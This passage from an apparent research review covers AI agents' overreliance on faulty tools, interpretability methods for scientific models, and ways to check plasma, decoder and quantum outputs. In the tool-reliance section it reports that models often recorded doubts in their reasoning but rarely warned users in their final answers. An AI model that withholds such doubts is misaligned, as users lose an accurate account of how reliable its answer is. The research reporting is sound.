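When a real tool gives a wrong answer, an agent may have no way to notice the error. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore planted errors themselves. They gave 14 models a web search, a second language model that summarises documents, and a program that runs code. None of these tools is a trained scientific model. For each tool, they took a correct result and changed the part that the answer depended on. For example, in the search results for a question about the German chancellor, they replaced the correct name with that of a former chancellor.

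| Tool | Wrong result adopted | Adopted although the model was right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The 68.0 percent overstates the problem. Without the search, the models answered only about 55 percent of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct answer to compare with a plausible wrong name. The last column is a better measure, though even there, there is some reason to trust a search engine over a model's memory. Other errors are harder to justify. The models adopted unrelated search results, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, 12.6 percent of the time. When the code's output was wrong by a factor of more than two, they adopted it 24.5 percent of the time.

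Larger models generally did better, but not with every tool. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted about half of the plausible but wrong search results. They gave up 33 to 40 percent of the answers they had got right without searching. All four have newer successors or rivals, which may behave differently.

The best evidence of overreliance is in the models' reasoning. Two Qwen models noted a conflict in 88 to 96 percent of the cases in which they went on to adopt a wrong number from the code. In 64 to 73 percent of these cases, their reasoning contained the correct value. But across the search and code tasks, only 4.2 percent of the final answers with an adopted error included a warning to the user. A scientist who reads only the answer may therefore miss doubts that the agent recorded in its reasoning.

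Yang and colleagues then tried to reduce the problem with extra instructions, which they tested on six models.

| Instruction | Wrong search results adopted | Accuracy with correct search results | Wrong code results adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 40.2% |
| Compare the result with what you know | 67.6% | 90.9% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicts with more tool calls | 70.0% | 94.2% | 30.4% |
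| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.6% |

Asking the models to compare results with their own knowledge worked best for search, but it also made them reject correct results. For document summaries, it lowered adoption from 39.0 to 29.3 percent and accuracy from 68.1 to 63.7 percent. Asking the models to verify results had a smaller effect on search and summaries, but did not reduce accuracy on either.

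Labels had little effect. When the team marked the wrong search results as having low reliability and told the models to consider the label, adoption fell from 75.4 to 70.3 percent. Similarly, a specialist's validity flag may change very few of the general model's answers, even when it reaches the model.

Further training didn't solve the problem either. The best result was a fall of 4.7 points for one model, which also lost 1.7 points of accuracy when given correct results. A simple classifier could distinguish correct from corrupted code results almost perfectly using the internal states of three models. Shifting those states during generation made one model more resistant to corrupted results and more accurate, but the other two gained little accuracy, and a strong shift made all three less accurate even when given correct results.

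For a tool with a known validity range, it seems safer for the harness, rather than the general model, to decide whether a prediction should be believed. The harness can withhold a prediction if the inputs are out of range, or attach a fixed warning to the final answer. PACMAN similarly doesn't run a plasma model when an essential measurement is missing.

### How good a tool has to be

An agent with a bad tool may do worse than an agent with no tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this by keeping the agent, its instructions and its permitted actions the same while varying whether the tool returned correct information, misleading information or none. The tools were a search of Wikipedia-style pages and, in a smaller test, a calculator, so this experiment had no scientific specialist either.

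The scores in the table run from 0 to 100. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the share of questions on which the tool must be right for the agent to do better with it than without it, assuming the tool is misleading on all the others.

| Task and model | Correct | None | Misleading | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 44% |
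| Multi-step questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 79% |
| Fact checking, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 77% |
| Arithmetic with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 55% |

For the first row, the calculation is (22.3 − 4.7)/(44.8 − 4.7) = 0.44. Qwen answers so few of these questions correctly on its own that a search tool could mislead it more than half the time and still be worth using. GPT-4o answers more of them correctly on its own, so misleading results can lower its accuracy further, and the tool has to be right about four times in five. If newer models do better still without tools, they need more accurate tools or better judgement about when to rely on them.

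Misleading results did much less damage when they appeared early and correct results could follow. Qwen then scored 39.1, close to its score with correct results throughout. An agent that uses a specialist outside its validity range may not get correct results later, because a trained network with fixed settings gives the same wrong answer each time the agent repeats the call. With slightly different inputs, it will often be wrong in the same direction.

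### The case for deference

The experiments make deference look worse than it is, because the researchers chose cases in which the tool was wrong or compared the agent with a perfect selector. In practice, an agent doesn't know in advance when the tool is wrong. In the example where the tool is right 80 percent of the time and the model 70 percent, both are right on 56 of every 100 questions. They disagree on 38, and the tool is right on 24 of those. If the agent picked a side at random, it would get 19 of the 38 right, for a total of 75 percent, which is worse than always deferring. To do better than 80 percent, it has to pick the right side in more than 24 of the 38 disagreements, or 63 percent.

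Wang and Vemuri also gave their graph neural network to two models from other families that fall below that line, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. The two models' answers matched the network's only 53 and 60 percent of the time, less often than Qwen's did. They were right 32 and 36 percent of the time, while the network alone would have been right 49 percent of the time.

The researchers also could not find a good rule for predicting the best source for each paper. They tried using the network's confidence, the number of linked papers, and how well the subjects of those papers agreed with each other and with the prediction. The most successful methods closed between a sixth and a third of the gap to the perfect selector. The rest of the gap may depend on information that none of these signals contain.

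Even an imperfect flag can help if the agent's own answers to the flagged questions are better than the tool's. Suppose the tool answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the flag marks 10 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the correct ones. The agent keeps the other 82 answers, of which 72 are right, and replaces the 18 flagged ones with its own. If it is right on 70 percent of those, the expected number of correct answers rises from 80 to 84.6. If the flagged questions are hard for the agent too and it is right on only 40 percent of them, the number falls to 79.2. Zhang and colleagues also found, in their attempts at repair, that rejecting bad evidence helped only if the agent's fallback was reliable.

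The general model's own opinion is a poor fallback on the physicist's question, because it would be a forecast made without any calculation. If the disruption predictor returns 3 percent with a flag, the general model should report both rather than substitute its own guess. It should also look for a source that can fail independently of the predictor, such as a slower simulation or the record of similar discharges.

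## How far a specialist's workings can be understood

When a disruption predictor returns 3 percent with a warning, a physicist may have three different questions about where the number came from. The first is what information the predictor's embedding contains, such as whether it represents a growing magnetic disturbance. The second is what made the predictor return 3 percent and not 30. The third is whether her agent's explanation describes that cause or merely sounds right.

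### Explaining the plasma and explaining the model

Suppose a predictor gives a discharge a 90 percent chance of disrupting, and the discharge disrupts. The general model explains that the density was too close to its limit, so the edge of the plasma cooled, the current shrank into a narrower channel, and the plasma became unstable. A physicist checks the measurements and agrees with every step.

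On this imaginary tokamak, however, operators switch on an extra camera whenever they plan to work near the density limit. Most disruptions in the training data therefore happened with the camera on, so the predictor learned to raise its estimate whenever the camera sends data. An engineer can discover this by running the predictor on altered copies of the same discharge.

| Input | Predicted risk |
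|---|---|
| Original data | 90% |
| Camera signal removed | 5% |
| Density lowered, camera signal kept | 88% |

The explanation correctly describes the plasma but not how the predictor works. This matters if the laboratory leaves the camera on all day, because the predictor will raise false alarms. If the camera breaks, the predictor will miss dangerous plasmas.

A general model that is given only the 90 percent risk has no information about the camera. Its training text says a lot about density limits, so it gives that textbook cause. If it can run the predictor, it can test its explanation by naming a change that should lower the risk and running the predictor with that change. If the predicted risk doesn't fall, the explanation is wrong about the predictor, even if the physics is sound. A fall is weaker evidence that the explanation is right, because another cause might respond to the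 same change, and the altered input may be a combination that no real discharge produces. Giving the general model the predictor's embedding doesn't guarantee a better explanation either. Kimi, for example, read a toxin's embedding as the name of a chemical.

### Linear probes

Probes like those that researchers used on protein embeddings can also show what other specialists encode. The simplest kind is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number in the embedding h by a trained weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold:

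score = w · h + b

Here w is the list of weights and b sets the threshold. Because the probe is simple, a high score suggests that the specialist has already done most of the computation.

In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) used probes to test how well models trained on DNA distinguish the DNA of bacteria from that of phages, the viruses that infect them. On the team's scale, 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier scored 0.979 with embeddings from a model called GENERanno, and 0.418 with embeddings from the same network before training, when its settings were random. This control matters because even a random network passes on some information about its input, which a probe can pick up. Small neural networks did only slightly better than linear probes, so the trained models had already separated the two kinds of DNA quite cleanly.

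The team also shuffled the letters within each sequence. This keeps the proportions of the four DNA letters but destroys their order, so a classifier that relied on the proportions would still score well. The scores fell to between 0 and 0.13.

Even so, the task was easier than the one biologists care about, which is finding *prophages*, stretches of phage DNA that have been inserted into a bacterium's genome. The classifier built on Evo 2, a much larger DNA model, scored 0.966 on separate fragments but 0.680 on whole genomes. Genomes contain other mobile stretches of DNA that resemble phages.

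A probe's results also depend on how its developers combine the embeddings. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, built a probe on Evo 2 to predict whether a genetic variant causes disease. The probe recorded which features occur together along the sequence, because averaging the embeddings over positions blurs those features.

A probe cannot show that the specialist uses the information the probe recovers. In the camera example, a probe might well recover the density from the predictor's internal states, but the density hardly affects the output. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) tested directly whether models that generate video use such information. The researchers found a direction in the internal states that indicated which way a ball was rolling, then pushed the states towards "right" in videos where the ball would otherwise have rolled left. This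 could reverse the ball's direction in all three models they tested.

### Sparse autoencoders

Someone has to choose what a probe looks for. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any given input. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* gives the equations for a model of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments:

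z = ReLU(W(x − c) + e),  x′ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here x is the embedding, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W, c, e and b are set during training. Each feature zᵢ has its own direction dᵢ, and adding up the active directions gives x′, an approximate copy of x. Training penalises both the difference between x and x′ and the total size of the features, so the network learns to rebuild each embedding from only a few features. In the nanobody model, x has 320 numbers and z has 10,240.

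People then look at the inputs that activate a feature and propose a name for it. The best-known scientific example comes from Evo 2, a model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA (*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2026). Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on one of the model's later layers, and feature 19746 seemed to mark phage DNA. In the bacterium *E. coli*, it was active on known prophages and on the short pieces of phage DNA that bacteria store elsewhere in the genome as a record of past infections. This is good evidence that the feature responds to phage sequences and not only to the surroundings of a prophage.

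Lindsey and colleagues tested the same feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It marked the prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its overall score was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for the classifier trained on Evo 2's embeddings and about 0.79 for geNomad, a conventional detection program. "Prophage feature" is therefore a fair description in *E. coli* but a less accurate one elsewhere. A feature named from a few clear examples needs this kind of test before anyone uses it to explain a prediction.

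### Changing a model's internal states

To find out what causes an output, researchers can change an internal state and see what happens. Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, did this with Walrus, a model that predicts how fluids and other continuous systems evolve. They ran it on simulations of two fluid layers sliding past each other, some with vortices and some with smooth flow. For each group they averaged the internal states just before the output stage, then subtracted:

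Δ = average with vortices − average without vortices

During a new prediction, the researchers added a chosen multiple of Δ to the model's internal states, then rescaled the states to their original length. Subtracting Δ gradually removed the vortices from a flow that had two large ones, and adding it produced vortices in a smooth flow.

Adding vortices is a more convincing result than removing them. Walrus predicts how much each part of the flow will change. An intervention that merely pushed those changes towards zero would keep the flow in its smooth starting state, which would look like successful removal, but it could not create a vortex.

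The team found similar directions for diffusion, which blurs the boundary between the fluids, and for the speed of the simulation. The directions also worked in other systems. The speed direction made shock waves in a gas move faster, and the vortex direction turned moving spots in a simulated chemical reaction into spirals, although no fluid flows in that reaction. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus has learned an abstract representation of rotation.

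The chemical result is the most surprising and the hardest to interpret. This reaction produces spirals by itself under other conditions, so many kinds of disturbance might cause them. Testing random directions of the same strength would be a useful comparison, but the team doesn't report doing so.

Some of the fluid results may also have a simpler explanation. In the first experiments, Δ held a separate set of numbers for every place in the flow, so adding it could partly paste in an average picture of a vortex. Subtracting this Δ turned the pressure pattern upside down, whereas removing a vortex should flatten it. Fear and colleagues then averaged Δ over all places, which made such pasting impossible. The resulting vortex was smaller and less well formed, even with a stronger push, but the pressure and velocity looked more natural. They leave open whether the steered flows are physically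 valid. When the starting flow was far from forming a vortex, creating one required a push that completely distorted the pressure and velocity.

These experiments show that people can control Walrus through Δ, but they are weaker evidence about what Walrus does without intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains that steering can push internal states outside the range that real inputs produce, and may even change a quantity that is the same for every real input. Changing such a quantity would control the model's output even though the quantity plays no part in its ordinary predictions.

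A stricter test copies an internal state from the model's run on one real input into its run on another, and checks whether the output changes as the difference between the inputs implies. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses a related check on language models, changing the internal state by no more than a real difference in input does.

A single internal direction may also leave out most of a model's representation of a physical quantity. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) describes an attempt to change the direction of motion encoded in a video model, using a separate probe to check the result. The average error stayed above 50 degrees when the change used up to five internal directions, and fell to 12 degrees when it used about 20. This is consistent with the Walrus result, because raising or lowering vorticity is a simpler change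 than turning motion to an exact angle.

### Similar representations in different models

If separately trained models organise their data in the same way, an explanation of one might also apply to others. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models, most of them specialists in molecules, materials or proteins. They mainly measured whether inputs that are close neighbours in one model are also close neighbours in another, because the individual numbers in two models' embeddings need not match.

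Models that read molecules as text strings were noticeably similar to models that read the positions of the atoms. For proteins, the similarity between sequence models and structure models was nearly twice the highest found for small molecules. Materials models also became more similar to the best one as their energy predictions improved. One would expect these results if the models were all learning the same physics.

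Part of the similarity arose because the small molecules in the comparison were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the string, which records the bonds, already determined most of each molecule's shape. Training data also had more influence than network design. A MACE model trained on small molecules differed from nearly all the materials models, including another MACE with almost the same design.

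When the team gave materials models molecules unlike their training data, nearly all the embeddings collapsed into a form that contained little information. The models then agreed more, by measures of overall structure, than they did on familiar materials. Agreement between models can therefore mean that they have all lost the same information, much as an ensemble's members can share a mistake.

Two embeddings may also not be interchangeable even if they give each input similar neighbours. A language model connected to one specialist model of stars did badly when researchers replaced that specialist with another of similar accuracy. Convergence is still useful for interpretation, because a feature found in several models on familiar inputs is less likely to be an accident of one training run, though researchers still have to identify what the feature represents and test that interpretation.

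### Plasma models and decoders

None of the experiments above examined the internal workings of a plasma model or a quantum decoder. The closest thing to a probe result is the finding that FusionMAE's embedding keeps some warning signs of a disruption. That finding doesn't identify the signs or show that FusionMAE uses them to restore missing signals.

Ho argues that science is a good place to test interpretations because known physical laws can show whether they are right. Decoders seem especially suitable because researchers know exactly which errors occurred in a simulation. They can probe each check's embedding for information about a leaked qubit nearby, then copy that embedding into an otherwise identical run without leakage and see whether the decoder changes its correction in the right way. For a real plasma, nobody has a complete record of the true state.

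### "Multimodal super-resolution"

Fusion researchers have used a network to learn about the plasma without explaining how the network works. In *Multimodal Super-Resolution*, Jalalvand, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a network called Diag2Diag to estimate the readings of one DIII-D instrument, which uses a laser to measure electron temperature and density, from the readings of others. The laser instrument takes about 200 readings a second, so it often misses the bursts of heat and particles at the plasma's edge, which last a millisecond or less.

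Diag2Diag receives data from magnetic sensors and several other instruments, some of them thousands of times faster than the laser. It learned from the moments when the laser fired in 4,000 discharges, then estimated what the laser would have measured between pulses. This raised the rate from 200 to a million values a second. The method can work because some laser pulses happen to land during a burst, so a large dataset covers every stage of one.

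The team checked the estimates against real measurements in two ways. First, they combined the laser readings from more than 20 bursts in one discharge. The bursts followed nearly the same course, so the combined readings showed the whole cycle, and Diag2Diag's estimate for a single burst followed them. Second, they compared the estimates with readings taken while the laser fired several pulses in quick succession, which it can do for a short time. The estimates matched those readings too.

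They then used the estimates to study how to prevent the bursts. Coils outside the plasma can suppress the bursts with small magnetic ripples. According to the leading theory, the ripples create *magnetic islands*, regions where the field lines reconnect, letting heat and particles spread quickly. An island should flatten the temperature and density around it. In the theory, islands form at the top and the foot of the *pedestal*, the steep drop in temperature and density at the plasma's edge. Earlier experiments had detected flattened temperature near the top, but nobody had measured temperature and density at both places together.

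In Diag2Diag's estimates, both quantities flattened at both places. When the coils switched off, the slopes recovered within 10 milliseconds, starting where the islands should have been. In a second discharge, the pressure flattened at the top of the pedestal while the bursts were absent, and the flat region matched the simulated island in position and width.

The team divided the work to avoid tuning the network towards the theory. Data scientists built Diag2Diag, an experimental physicist extracted the plasma profiles from its estimates, and another physicist ran the simulation. They compared the results only at the end. The results did not fully agree, as the density at the foot of the pedestal changed differently in the profiles than in the simulation. The team attributes this difference to the laser's limited spatial resolution and to simplifications in the simulation.

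The 2024 preprint presents this as the first experimental verification of the theory. The journal version, *Multimodal super-resolution* (2025), more cautiously calls it a new observation in support of the theory. The Department of Energy's *Filling in the Gaps* (2026) returns to the stronger wording, saying the data "confirmed" how the islands suppress bursts. The journal's wording fits the evidence best. The flattening appears in Diag2Diag's estimates, which depend on relations between instruments that it learned from many kinds of discharge. If the magnetic ripples change those relations, the estimates could be wrong where they matter for the theory. Firing the laser in rapid succession as the coils switch off would test the theory more directly.

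None of these checks required knowing how Diag2Diag arrives at its estimates. The islands explain the plasma's behaviour, and that explanation doesn't depend on whether anything inside the network corresponds to an island.

### Whether unfamiliar features are new science

Some researchers hope to learn from the network itself. If a specialist predicts something that no person can, its internal states may contain a concept that scientists lack. The best evidence that people can learn such concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in its internal states. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, then looked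 for concepts that human players didn't already know.

They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one it had considered. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the internal states along the two lines, a concept is a direction v that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, with v kept as simple as possible. The team kept a concept only if example positions helped a weaker version of AlphaZero find the right moves in new positions. They also required the concept to fit the internal states from AlphaZero's own games better than those from human games.

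Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. Their results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, which weakened the opponent's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work, and only then retreated it to that square. The grandmasters found such ideas useful but unnatural, and Schut and colleagues admit that their own descriptions may not capture the concepts fully. People can apparently learn ideas from a network even when nobody can describe those ideas precisely.

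The human part of the study is small, and no grandmasters studied random positions for comparison. The team did make that comparison with the weaker AlphaZero, which learned more from concept examples than from random AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Chess concepts are also easy to test, because strong programs can evaluate the resulting position. In a plasma model, by contrast, an unfamiliar feature could reflect a new physical effect, a faulty sensor or the operators' habits.

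The opposing view is that scientists don't need to understand a specialist if they can check its predictions from outside, as Jalalvand and colleagues did. Its supporters also question how representative the published features are. The Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays features that correspond to known genomic concepts and ranks them by how accurately they identify those concepts. This is a sensible design for a viewer, but the features it leaves out may matter just as much to the model's predictions. If 200 of 10,000 features have clear names, for example, excellent examples of those 200 don't show what the other 9,800 do.

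Lindsey and colleagues' search for prophages gives some idea of how often an unexpected result turns out to be a discovery. The team found 305 regions that at least two of their models identified as prophages but the published annotations did not. After a manual review, they classified 22 as likely phages and 92 as possible ones. Most of the rest had only weak signs of a phage or belonged to other kinds of mobile DNA. The models therefore led to probable discoveries, but the team checked them using known phage genes rather than an explanation of the models.

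Outside checks are probably enough when they cover the conditions in which a laboratory will use the specialist. They are least reassuring when conditions change, as when the imaginary tokamak's operators leave the camera on. In that case, someone who knew what the predictor responds to would see the problem before the first false alarm.

The chess study also suggests a way to learn from a feature that activates before some disruptions but that no physicist can name. Physicists could study discharges in which the feature was active, then try to predict the outcome of new ones. If their predictions improved more than those of colleagues who had studied randomly chosen discharges, they would have learned something about plasmas, even if it took them years to describe it.

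## Checking outputs that people cannot read

A plasma forecast consists of thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether they are right. People can still check the forecast without understanding the specialist model behind it. The value of a check depends on what it tests, what resources it requires, and whether it relies on the same assumptions as the model.

### Seven kinds of check

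| Check | What a pass shows | Cost | Assumptions shared with the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A statement follows from its premises | Hard to write, cheap to check | None, but the premises may not fit the device |
| Exact constraint | The output has a property that every correct answer has | Seconds to minutes | None |
| Conservation law | The quantities add up | Seconds, if every term is known | Any terms that the specialist estimated |
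| Slower code | The specialist and the code agree on this case | Minutes to days | Nearly all, if the specialist learned from that code |
| Experiment | The forecast held in this run | Machine time, sometimes risk to the machine | Few, apart from the sensors |
| Agreement between models | Other models give similar answers | One run per model | Often the training data |
| The specialist's own confidence | Similar cases usually turned out right | Almost nothing | All |

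The table starts with the checks whose results need the least interpretation. Experiments come fifth because a forecast can fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a broken heating beam. But for a question about tomorrow's plasma, an experiment is the only listed check that involves the plasma itself. Formal proof hardly applies to specialist models. It suits results that people can write as formulas, like the plasma solutions that Gemini 4 agents helped to extend.

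*Autonomous Research Agents*, an August 2026 survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, orders the checks differently. It ranks them by how reliably a pass shows that a claim is true, and by how hard it is for an agent to pass without being right. Formal proof comes first, followed by executable tests, such as running a program on data it has not seen. Experiments and simulators share third place, followed by citations, learned scoring models, human experts, weak signals such as agreement between agents, and finally the model's own assessment.

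This order suits the software research that the survey mainly covers, but parts of it are doubtful for specialised scientific models. An executable test covers only what its author thought to check. A program could confirm that every predicted temperature is positive and within the usual range, and the plasma could still disrupt. The order also puts experiments and simulators at the same level, which hides the most important difference for a surrogate. The surrogate may have learned its errors from the simulator, so comparing the two would not reveal them.

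The low rank that Ding and colleagues give human experts is also debatable. They rank experts low because an agent can mislead them, but when Joglekar's agent-assisted analysis used the wrong array, every automatic test missed the error and a person caught it.

The survey argues more convincingly that a check supports one claim and not a whole system. If an agent reports that a simulation finished without errors and that the physicist's plan is therefore safe, the software has checked only the first claim.

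### Counting a decoder's failures

A quantum decoder's correction must account for the syndrome exactly, but a wrong correction can also do this, as the three-bit code shows. In one of the simulations that Howe, Maurya and colleagues (2026) report in *TCBP-JOBS*, with an error rate of 0.4 percent, their decoder got 11,641 of 180,224 runs wrong, and every wrong correction satisfied the parity checks.

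Engineers therefore judge a decoder by how often it fails when they know the right answer. They know it in a simulation, and also in an experiment that stores a known state and reads it out again. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the number of clean runs needed for 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p:

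N = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Testing for a rate below 10⁻⁶ requires 3 million runs, which take 30 seconds at 10 microseconds each. Testing for a rate below 10⁻¹² requires 3 × 10¹² runs, which take 347 days at the same speed.

Large quantum computers need rates like 10⁻¹² because they may have to perform billions of operations on thousands of protected qubits. Ten microseconds is also optimistic for an accurate decoder. Howe and colleagues' decoder took about 150 microseconds per run at an error rate of 0.1 percent, which would turn the year into 14 years on one graphics processor. In 2 million such runs it had no failures, and all they could conclude was that the rate was below 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. (This is slightly higher than 3/N because they used a two-sided interval.)

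A test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. Measuring the rate to within about 10 percent takes about 100 failures, which means about 10¹⁴ runs if the rate is 10⁻¹² per run. *Rare Event Simulation of Quantum Error-Correcting Circuits* (2025) gives the same figure. Many processors can share the runs in a simulation, but a laboratory with one quantum computer has to do them all on that machine.

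### Extrapolating to rare failures

One way to fill the gap is to measure small codes and extrapolate to larger ones. On Google's Willow processor, a distance-7 code had an error of 0.143 percent per round, and errors fell by a factor of 2.14 for each increase of two in distance. If that factor held, the error at distance d would be

0.00143 / 2.14^((d − 7)/2)

and would drop below 10⁻¹² at distance 63. That code needs 7,937 qubits. Small mistakes in the factor add up over 28 steps. If it were 2.04 instead of 2.14, the error at distance 63 would be almost four times as high.

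The larger risk is that the factor does not hold. The extrapolation assumes that bigger processors have equally good qubits, that the decoder works as well on bigger codes, and that no new kind of error takes over. The Willow team tested the last assumption with repetition codes, which need fewer qubits and reach distance 29 on the same processor. They found bursts of correlated errors about once an hour, or once in 3 billion rounds. This is about 300 times more often than a target error rate of 10⁻¹² per round allows, and nobody could have predicted the bursts from the small surface codes.

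Another method keeps the code and extrapolates from high physical error rates to low ones. Beverland, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Fail fast*, describe three ways to do this. They start from the formula

P(q) = Σ f(w) · C(N,w) · qʷ · (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ʷ

Here N is the number of places where a fault can occur, q is the probability of each fault, and C(N,w) counts the ways to choose w faults. The unknown is f(w), the share of those choices that make the decoder fail. When q is small, the smallest failing sets of faults dominate the sum, but random sampling can miss them completely. For a related code of distance 21, only about one in 10¹⁸ of the smallest candidate sets causes a failure.

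- **Fitting a curve.** The team measures f(w) where failures are common and extends it to small w with a formula. This assumes that the formula keeps its shape where there are no data.
- **Counting the smallest failures.** They search for the smallest sets of faults that would defeat an ideal decoder. The result limits how good any decoder can be, but a real one may fail on smaller sets.
- **Splitting.** They measure the failure rate at a high q, then multiply it by a series of ratios between neighbouring values of q. To estimate each ratio, a program starts from a failing set of faults, adds or removes one fault at a time, and keeps only changes after which the decoder still fails.

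Splitting can miss failing sets that the program can't reach from others by such small changes. Beverland and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from many different failures. Nobody knows in general how long the program has to run. *Fast and accurate rare-event simulation by Markov chain Monte Carlo* (October 2026) proposes a rule for choosing the next change that is meant to speed up the program.

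The three methods make different assumptions about the decoder, so agreement between them is reassuring. But all three assume that hardware faults follow the simulated noise, so none of them would have found Willow's hourly bursts.

Howe and colleagues' results show why rare failures are worth measuring. Their decoder uses a small trained network to estimate which faults are likely. On a code that protects 12 qubits with 144 data qubits, it was about as accurate as the much slower Tesseract decoder at physical error rates of 0.1 to 0.4 percent, and sometimes more accurate. Splitting showed that Tesseract was more accurate at 0.05 percent and below. Tesseract corrected some combinations of only four faults that the learned decoder did not.

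Failures that take only four faults hardly matter at high error rates, where larger sets of faults cause most failures. But when the error rate q falls tenfold, four-fault failures become 10,000 times rarer, while five-fault failures become 100,000 times rarer. Testing at conveniently high error rates can therefore lead people to choose the wrong decoder for a machine with a lower error rate.

### Quantum computations that no classical computer can repeat

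Counting failures requires a known answer, and a quantum computer is most useful where nobody has one. Some answers are still easy to check. If a quantum computer factors a large number, any laptop can multiply the factors to confirm that they give the original number. Most simulations of molecules and materials have no check this easy.

In 2019, Google's 53-qubit Sycamore processor drew samples from random circuits. Scoring the samples required probabilities that only a classical simulation could provide, and the full circuit was too hard to simulate. The team therefore scored simpler circuits and extrapolated to the full one, much as others do with error-correcting codes.

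In March 2025, a team including JPMorganChase and Quantinuum reported a test at the edge of what classical computers can do. A 56-qubit processor had only a few seconds to answer each random circuit, too little time for a classical computer to fake the answer. Supercomputers then checked a selection of the answers. This kind of check stops working once the circuits become too large for the supercomputers.

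In Google's Quantum Echoes experiment, published in October 2025, the team ran a circuit forwards on up to 65 of Willow's qubits, disturbed one qubit, ran the circuit backwards, and measured how far the disturbance had spread. Google estimated that this was 13,000 times faster than the best known classical method on a supercomputer. The result is a number that a second quantum processor of similar quality should reproduce, whereas two lists of random samples would differ even if both processors worked perfectly. Agreement between two processors is good evidence that the number is correct, but weaker evidence if they share the same design and errors.

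Cryptography offers a check that needs no second processor. In 2018 Urmila Mahadev proved that someone with an ordinary computer can verify any quantum computation by exchanging messages with the quantum computer, as long as the quantum computer can't break a certain kind of encryption. The full protocol needs far more reliable qubits than the experiments above had. A simpler idea is to mix in test computations with known answers, disguised so that the quantum computer can't treat them differently. Physicists at Oxford demonstrated a small version with a trapped ion and single photons in 2024.

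These protocols verify that the processor ran the requested circuit. If an agent wrote a circuit for the wrong molecule, the answer would pass verification and still be useless.

### Force balance and energy in a plasma forecast

A program could test a forecast for force balance, which would catch a predicted pressure that the predicted magnetic field can't hold. The test would miss a disruption that starts from a balanced but unstable plasma. It is also uninformative if the field and pressure come from EFIT, which assumes force balance. Steiner and colleagues left physics-based tests of IGNITE to future work, so nobody knows how often its forecasts would pass.

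Energy conservation is easier to apply. Suppose the beams, the microwaves and the plasma's own current supply 5 megawatts of heat. In 50 milliseconds they deliver 0.25 megajoules, so a forecast in which the stored energy rises by 0.4 megajoules must be wrong. A forecast in which the plasma loses heat too slowly is harder to catch, because turbulence carries heat out at a rate that physicists can't calculate exactly.

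Checking a model's outputs against a conservation law also tests nothing if the developers built the law into the model. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model of the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. The model calculates the change in stored energy as heating minus losses, and small networks help to estimate the terms. Its forecasts obey this equation even if the networks get the losses badly wrong.

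### Rerunning the simulation

Running the slower code that a network was trained to imitate can catch errors that a conservation law would miss. In *Deep-Learning based surrogate models for plasma exhaust simulations*, Dasbach, Brezinsek and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate, SOLPS-NN, on several thousand runs of the edge-plasma code SOLPS-ITER, then compared it with new runs of the same code. Its median error in electron temperature at the outer divertor target was about 1 electronvolt. Some individual predictions were much further off, and the team notes that nothing limits how large such errors can get. It is therefore worth checking important predictions with a new SOLPS-ITER run.

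Even the most sophisticated SOLPS-ITER simulations rarely match measurements to within 1 electronvolt. Dasbach and colleagues conclude that their surrogate is probably much closer to the simulations than the simulations are to reality. Rerunning a simulation to check the surrogate would therefore reveal the surrogate's error but not the simulation's own, which is probably larger.

For example, some of their simulations show a false temperature peak at the edge of the target, caused by a simplified description of the pump. A surrogate that reproduces this peak scores better than one that leaves it out. A code that models the gas in more detail might expose the mistake, but it would take more computing time and rely on assumptions of its own.

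### Predict-first experiments at TCV

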